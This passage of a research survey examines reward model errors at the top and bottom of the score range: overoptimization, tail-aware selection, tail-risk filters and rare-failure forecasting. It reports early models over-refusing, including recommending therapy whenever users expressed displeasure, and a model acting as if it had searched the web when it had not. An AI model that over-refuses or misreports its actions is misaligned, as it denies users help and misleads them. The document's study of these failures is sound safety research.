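Light-tailed errors are not enough to make high scores trustworthy either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one point of average quality have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet mean quality falls from 0.88 at a score of +2 to 0.45 at +3 and 0.33 at +5, because nearly all the highest scores come from middling responses with large errors. (The paper gives the limit at extreme scores as 0, but the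 calculation gives 1, which is still only the top of the middling range.) The researchers think this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization.

Starling 7B also had the worst top-scoring eighth of the 13 reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on programs. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different responses, but the roughly normal scores on chat responses did not predict the failure on code.

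### Adjusting selection to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the distribution of scores to decide how cautious to be on each prompt. They scale scores to run from 0 to 1 and apply a version of the Hill formula to the distance below 1:

κ = average of log[(1 − next score down) / (1 − score)] over the K highest scores.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use it to mean rare, enormous scores, which a bounded scale rules out. If the top three scores are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 and the next is 0.90, κ is 0.92. If the top three are 0.52, 0.51 and 0.505 and the next is 0.50, κ is 0.02.

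When κ is small, the method gives each response a weight that rises exponentially with its score, which strongly favors the highest-scoring responses. When κ is large, the weight rises only linearly, so lower-scoring responses are more likely to be selected. In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 responses per prompt, the method avoided the late decline seen with best-of-n and reached higher accuracy than a rule that was always cautious.

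These tests support the selection method, but κ does not measure error. On an easy question, most responses may be right and deserve scores near the maximum, and κ would still indicate a need for caution. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 responses, that it is misleading when scores form several clusters, and that some settings need validation.

Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the highest scores predicts where limiting n helps, and found an AUC of only 0.355 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.59). Because the interval includes 0.5, the spread was not reliably worse than guessing, but the result gave no sign that it was useful. This did not test Best-of-Tails, which needs a known maximum score that the data did not provide.

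### Why scores alone cannot settle the question

Gui and colleagues explain the poor result with Bayes' rule. For responses that are either right or wrong,

odds of being right at score s = overall odds × (density of s among right responses) / (density of s among wrong responses).

The distribution of all scores is a mixture of the densities for right and wrong responses, and the evaluator can't separate them without labels. Suppose half of all responses are right, and 1% of responses score above some level. If 1.8% of the right responses and 0.2% of the wrong ones score that high, then 90% of the high scorers are right. If the two percentages are swapped, only 10% are right, but the evaluator could see exactly the same scores.

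The same reasoning applies to disagreement between reward models and to unfamiliarity. If different responses counted as right, reward models that are already trained would still give the same scores, and the network that measures unfamiliarity would still have the same prediction error. These signals are evidence about quality only if the evaluator assumes that errors tend to cause disagreement or to occur in unusual text. Labeled experiments can support that assumption for the tasks they cover, but it may fail for the highest-scoring responses on a new task.

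### Searching for errors directly

Some errors are obvious once an evaluator finds them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by scoring every possible one-token response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten reward models with vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

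One of the models gave its top score, 4.56, to "LOVE." Its lowest-scoring tokens included "Hitler" at −9.5, but also "pathologist" and "blacks," both at −9.25. A reader can see that something is wrong with these scores without expert labels. Across the models, Christian and colleagues found systematically low scores for references to several identity groups, possibly a side effect of training against harmful output. The models also overvalued common words. They ranked tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer, although nine of the ten were in the top 20 on the original RewardBench.

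For this prompt and response length, exhaustive scoring finds the highest and lowest scores with certainty, which no sample can do. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token responses, so the method can't be extended to much longer responses. For those, the researchers used a search that improves a response step by step, which can miss the true extremes. Exhaustive scoring also counts every token equally, however unlikely a language model is to write it, so it can prove that an error exists but not show how often best-of-n or reinforcement learning would encounter it.

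Rewriting a response without changing its meaning can reveal reward model errors on longer text. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the prompts and responses in existing comparisons, using methods that include paraphrasing and changes designed for Python code, and checks whether the reward model still prefers the same response. In one example, the prompt asks for two species that live in the sea. The better response is "Shark and dolphin," and the worse one is a sentence about the ocean's many creatures. If a reward model reverses its choice after a faithful paraphrase, it must be wrong either before or after the change. The benchmark focuses on rankings because few rewrites preserve meaning exactly, so small changes in score may be justified.

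These tests work without quality labels because the evaluator already knows that the two versions are equally good. If their scores differ by d, at least one score must be wrong by d/2 or more, no matter where the evaluator sets the zero point. In the example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the two correct Wimbledon winners scored 18 points apart, so at least one score was off by 9 or more.

An evaluator could also paraphrase the top 1% of responses and measure how far their scores fall. A large average fall would suggest that many of the responses scored so high partly because of their exact wording. But this test measures inconsistency rather than error, so a reward model that gives top scores to every paraphrase of the same false claim would still pass.

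## What is different about the bottom of the range?

Best-of-n almost never selects the lowest-scoring responses, so the low end matters mainly to developers who use a reward model to block bad responses, or who train a language model to improve its worst responses rather than its average ones. Finding errors at the low end also requires a different search, because the most dangerous bad responses are the ones that don't get low scores.

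### Filters and risk-averse training

A filter rejects every response that scores below a threshold. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe a way to set the threshold. They sample several responses to each prompt and have raters score the harm in each. They then find the loosest threshold on an automatic harm score that keeps the rated harm of accepted responses within a chosen limit. If no response passes, the language model declines to answer.

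They apply the limit to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose a language model writes ten responses with qualities −9, −3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Their average is 1.2, but their CVaR at 20%, the mean of the worst two, is −6. A second model always writes responses of quality 1. Ordinary training would favor the first model for its higher average, whereas training on CVaR would favor the second.

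*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR as a training objective. The method ranks sampled responses by reward and updates the language model on the lowest-scoring ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train a single model whose caution the user can adjust. They rely on an equivalent formula,

CVaR at level α = maximum over η of [η − (average shortfall below η) / α].

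In the example, η = −3 gives the maximum. Only the response at −9 falls below −3, by 6, so the average shortfall over the ten responses is 0.6 and the maximum is −3 − 0.6/0.2 = −6.

In practice, the qualities are estimated by reward model scores, and a response that scores above η adds nothing to the shortfall. Suppose the reward model gives the worst response a score of +4 instead of −9. The lowest two scores are then −3 and 1, so the measured CVaR rises from −6 to −1. Training on the lowest-scoring fifth then leaves out the worst response.

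Published gains are therefore hard to interpret. On a safety task, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with the earlier method on its worst tenth of responses averaged 8.5 across its worst fifth, while a model trained on its worst nine-tenths averaged 5.6. Those scores came from a learned harm model. A different AI judge broadly supported the main comparisons, but the researchers left human scoring of the worst responses to future work.

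### Bad responses that score well

At the bottom of the range, a reward model can score a good response too low, so that a filter blocks it and the user gets a needless refusal. It can also score a terrible response too high, so that the filter lets it through. An evaluator can find the first kind of mistake by labeling blocked responses, but not the second, because those terrible responses score above the bottom tail.

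Suppose a language model writes a million responses, and one in 10,000 is catastrophic. The reward model puts half of the catastrophic ones in its bottom 1% and scores the other half above its median.

| Score range | Responses | Catastrophic | Labels per catastrophe found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |
| 1% to 50% | 490,000 | 0 | none to find |
| Top half | 500,000 | 50 | 10,000 |

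An evaluator who labels the entire bottom 1% will find 50 catastrophic responses and may conclude that the filter works well. The other 50 are in the top half and are much harder to find. A random sample of 10,000 responses from the top half would miss all of them 37% of the time. Even if the sample contained no catastrophic responses, by the rule of three there could still be as many as 150 in the top half.

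An AI judge could screen all 500,000 responses. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, it would flag about 500 safe responses and at most 50 catastrophic ones, and experts could check that many. But the experts would never see the catastrophic responses the judge failed to flag, and there would be many of these if the judge shared the reward model's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by having raters score every candidate response, whatever its automatic score. Their guarantee then holds even if the automatic score is inaccurate, though an inaccurate score makes the system reject more responses that are acceptable. The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the rated ones.

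The method needs many ratings. The experiments set the threshold using 6,000 prompts with up to 32 responses each, which could mean 192,000 ratings. A toxicity classifier stood in for the human rater, and a deliberately biased version of it produced the automatic score. The strictest limit covered the worst tenth of outcomes, and 6,000 prompts are too few to control a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

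### What happens when people choose the worse response

Bai and colleagues deliberately collected data from the bottom of the range. In their helpfulness comparisons, crowdworkers chose the better response at each turn, and the conversation continued from that response. In the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, so the conversations grew steadily worse. This let the crowdworkers explore the models' weaknesses thoroughly.

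As a result, the harmlessness data contained few sophisticated replies to harmful requests, especially after the first turn. Yet the trained language model scored in the upper tail for harmlessness, because a simple refusal was enough to score well. Many early versions were so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their helpfulness scores, by contrast, stayed within the range the comparisons covered. The 22,000 later comparisons from improved models all concerned helpfulness, so they didn't fill the gap in the harmlessness data.

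Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommend that crowdworkers choose the best response in future, although some who tried this found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply. With only two responses, choosing the more harmful one also identifies the less harmful one, so an interface could keep asking which is more harmful and continue the conversation from either response at random.

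The reward model learned something about bad responses from the harmlessness data. On a separate set of conversations, it scored responses that people had marked as harmful significantly lower than the rest. But this difference doesn't show how many of the harmful responses still scored well.

### Agreement about harm

People can agree almost perfectly when a request is plainly harmful and a written rubric defines failure. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people reviewed responses to harmful requests and agreed in 182 of 183 cases on whether the language model had complied unsafely (0.96 after correcting for chance). Readers of good short stories agree far less, so labels for blatant harm may be more reliable than labels for excellence.

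When harm is uncommon, a high agreement rate can hide disagreement about the cases that matter. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that two people agreed on 92.6% of labels, with an agreement score of 0.66 after correcting for chance. One marked 161 items as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that they labeled about 1,050 items, both marked about 93 as harmful, and disagreed on about 78 others. They therefore agreed on just over half of the items that either person marked as harmful.

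Agreement also falls near the boundary of a rule. In *BabelSafe* (2026), annotators saw the relevant safety rule and judged whether a text violated it. They matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but 72.6% on responses written to be close to the boundary. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 between people on borderline prompts that an automatic safety classifier had got wrong.

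Some harms are hard to recognize without relevant experience. *DisaBench* (2026) examines responses that may harm disabled people and finds that chance-corrected agreement between annotators averaged only 0.31. Agreement was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. When rating prompts, annotators ranked categories of harm in nearly the same order but disagreed about their severity, and each gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own disability. A majority vote could therefore overrule the person most able to notice the harm.

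Raters don't always agree about severe harm either. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses on a five-point scale. For one of the four language models, disagreement exceeded 20% at the most harmful end.

Expert preferences are a poor substitute for direct safety ratings. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between medical answers and also rated each answer's safety. In 46% of 5,162 votes, the preferred answer was no safer than the other, and in 4% it was less safe. Many of the ties may have been between two safe answers, so the clinicians weren't necessarily choosing badly. But a reward model that learns only from their choices gets no reliable safety signal from nearly half of them.

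### Two bad responses, or one of each

Comparing two responses shows which is safer, but not whether either is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular datasets. In one, PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. One prompt asked how to hide a license plate in order to steal gas, and the preferred response helped. In the other, HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the rejected responses safe, including a refusal to reveal a senator's home address. Only 11.8% of all the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

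Since comparisons constrain only score differences, comparing one terrible response with another can't teach a reward model that both belong below a filter's threshold.

Safety benchmarks mostly have the same limitation. *RewardBench* (2024) measures accuracy on pairs, and so does the safety test in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which has 1,183 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. A reward model can get full marks on such a test and still be useless as a filter:

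| Prompt | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | −1 |

Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold high enough to block the unsafe response to the first prompt will also block the safe response to the second. A filter test should apply one threshold to all prompts and report how many safe responses it blocks and how many unsafe ones it passes. The test also needs dangerous responses, and ordinary weak ones, such as the low-reward pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, cannot replace them.

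### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Several recent methods estimate how often a language model produces a rare bad output without waiting for it to appear in a random sample. A prompt that usually gets a safe response may get a harmful one on a small fraction of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that fraction, p, for each test prompt, take the ten largest values and fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of how rare it is for a prompt to have a p that high.

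Suppose p is at least one in a million for the most dangerous 1% of prompts and at least one in 1,000 for the most dangerous 0.1%. The exponent has halved, from −6 to −3. If the line continues, the exponent halves with every further factor of ten, so p should be about 3% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 18% for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In their main misuse tests, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the line continues beyond the test data, that later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. Most of the tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring harm in general would have required far more sampling.

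Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make harmful responses more common and then correct for having done so. They alter a language model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample from that version, and calculate

estimated rate = average of [1 if harmful, otherwise 0] × (probability under original model / probability under unsafe version).

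Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. In the experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

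This method requires access to the language model's parameters and a reliable judge of harm. It can also miss a kind of harmful response that the unsafe version of the model rarely writes. The estimates apply only to the exact wording of a prompt. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the paraphrase with the largest effect, out of 25, raised one model's rate of harmful responses from 0.02% to 45%.

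Judge error matters even more when ordinary sampling draws thousands of responses per prompt. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts when asked once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. With that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of prompts even if every response were safe.

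In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the previous one, four stages reach the worst one in 10,000. They tested the method on excessive length and repetition, which a program can measure. The resulting probabilities apply to artificial prompts and don't estimate how often users will encounter the behavior. The search also needs a severity score to guide it. If that score came from the reward model, the search would move toward responses the reward model already scores low and away from the ones it wrongly scores high.

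In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used real ChatGPT conversations as realistic prompts and had an unreleased model write the next response. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates of misbehavior correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

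This approach cannot measure the rarest failures directly. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations. The same AI graders produced both the predicted and the actual rates, so a harm they missed before and after release would not count as a forecasting error.

All four methods measure the language model, but an evaluator can use the harmful responses they find to test the reward model. In the importance-sampling example, if the reward model scored 40 of the 100 harmful responses above the filter's threshold, the filter would miss 40% of the harm on that prompt. Real responses have unequal weights, so the evaluator would add up the weights of the missed responses instead of counting them. The result would still leave out any harm the judge failed to recognize.
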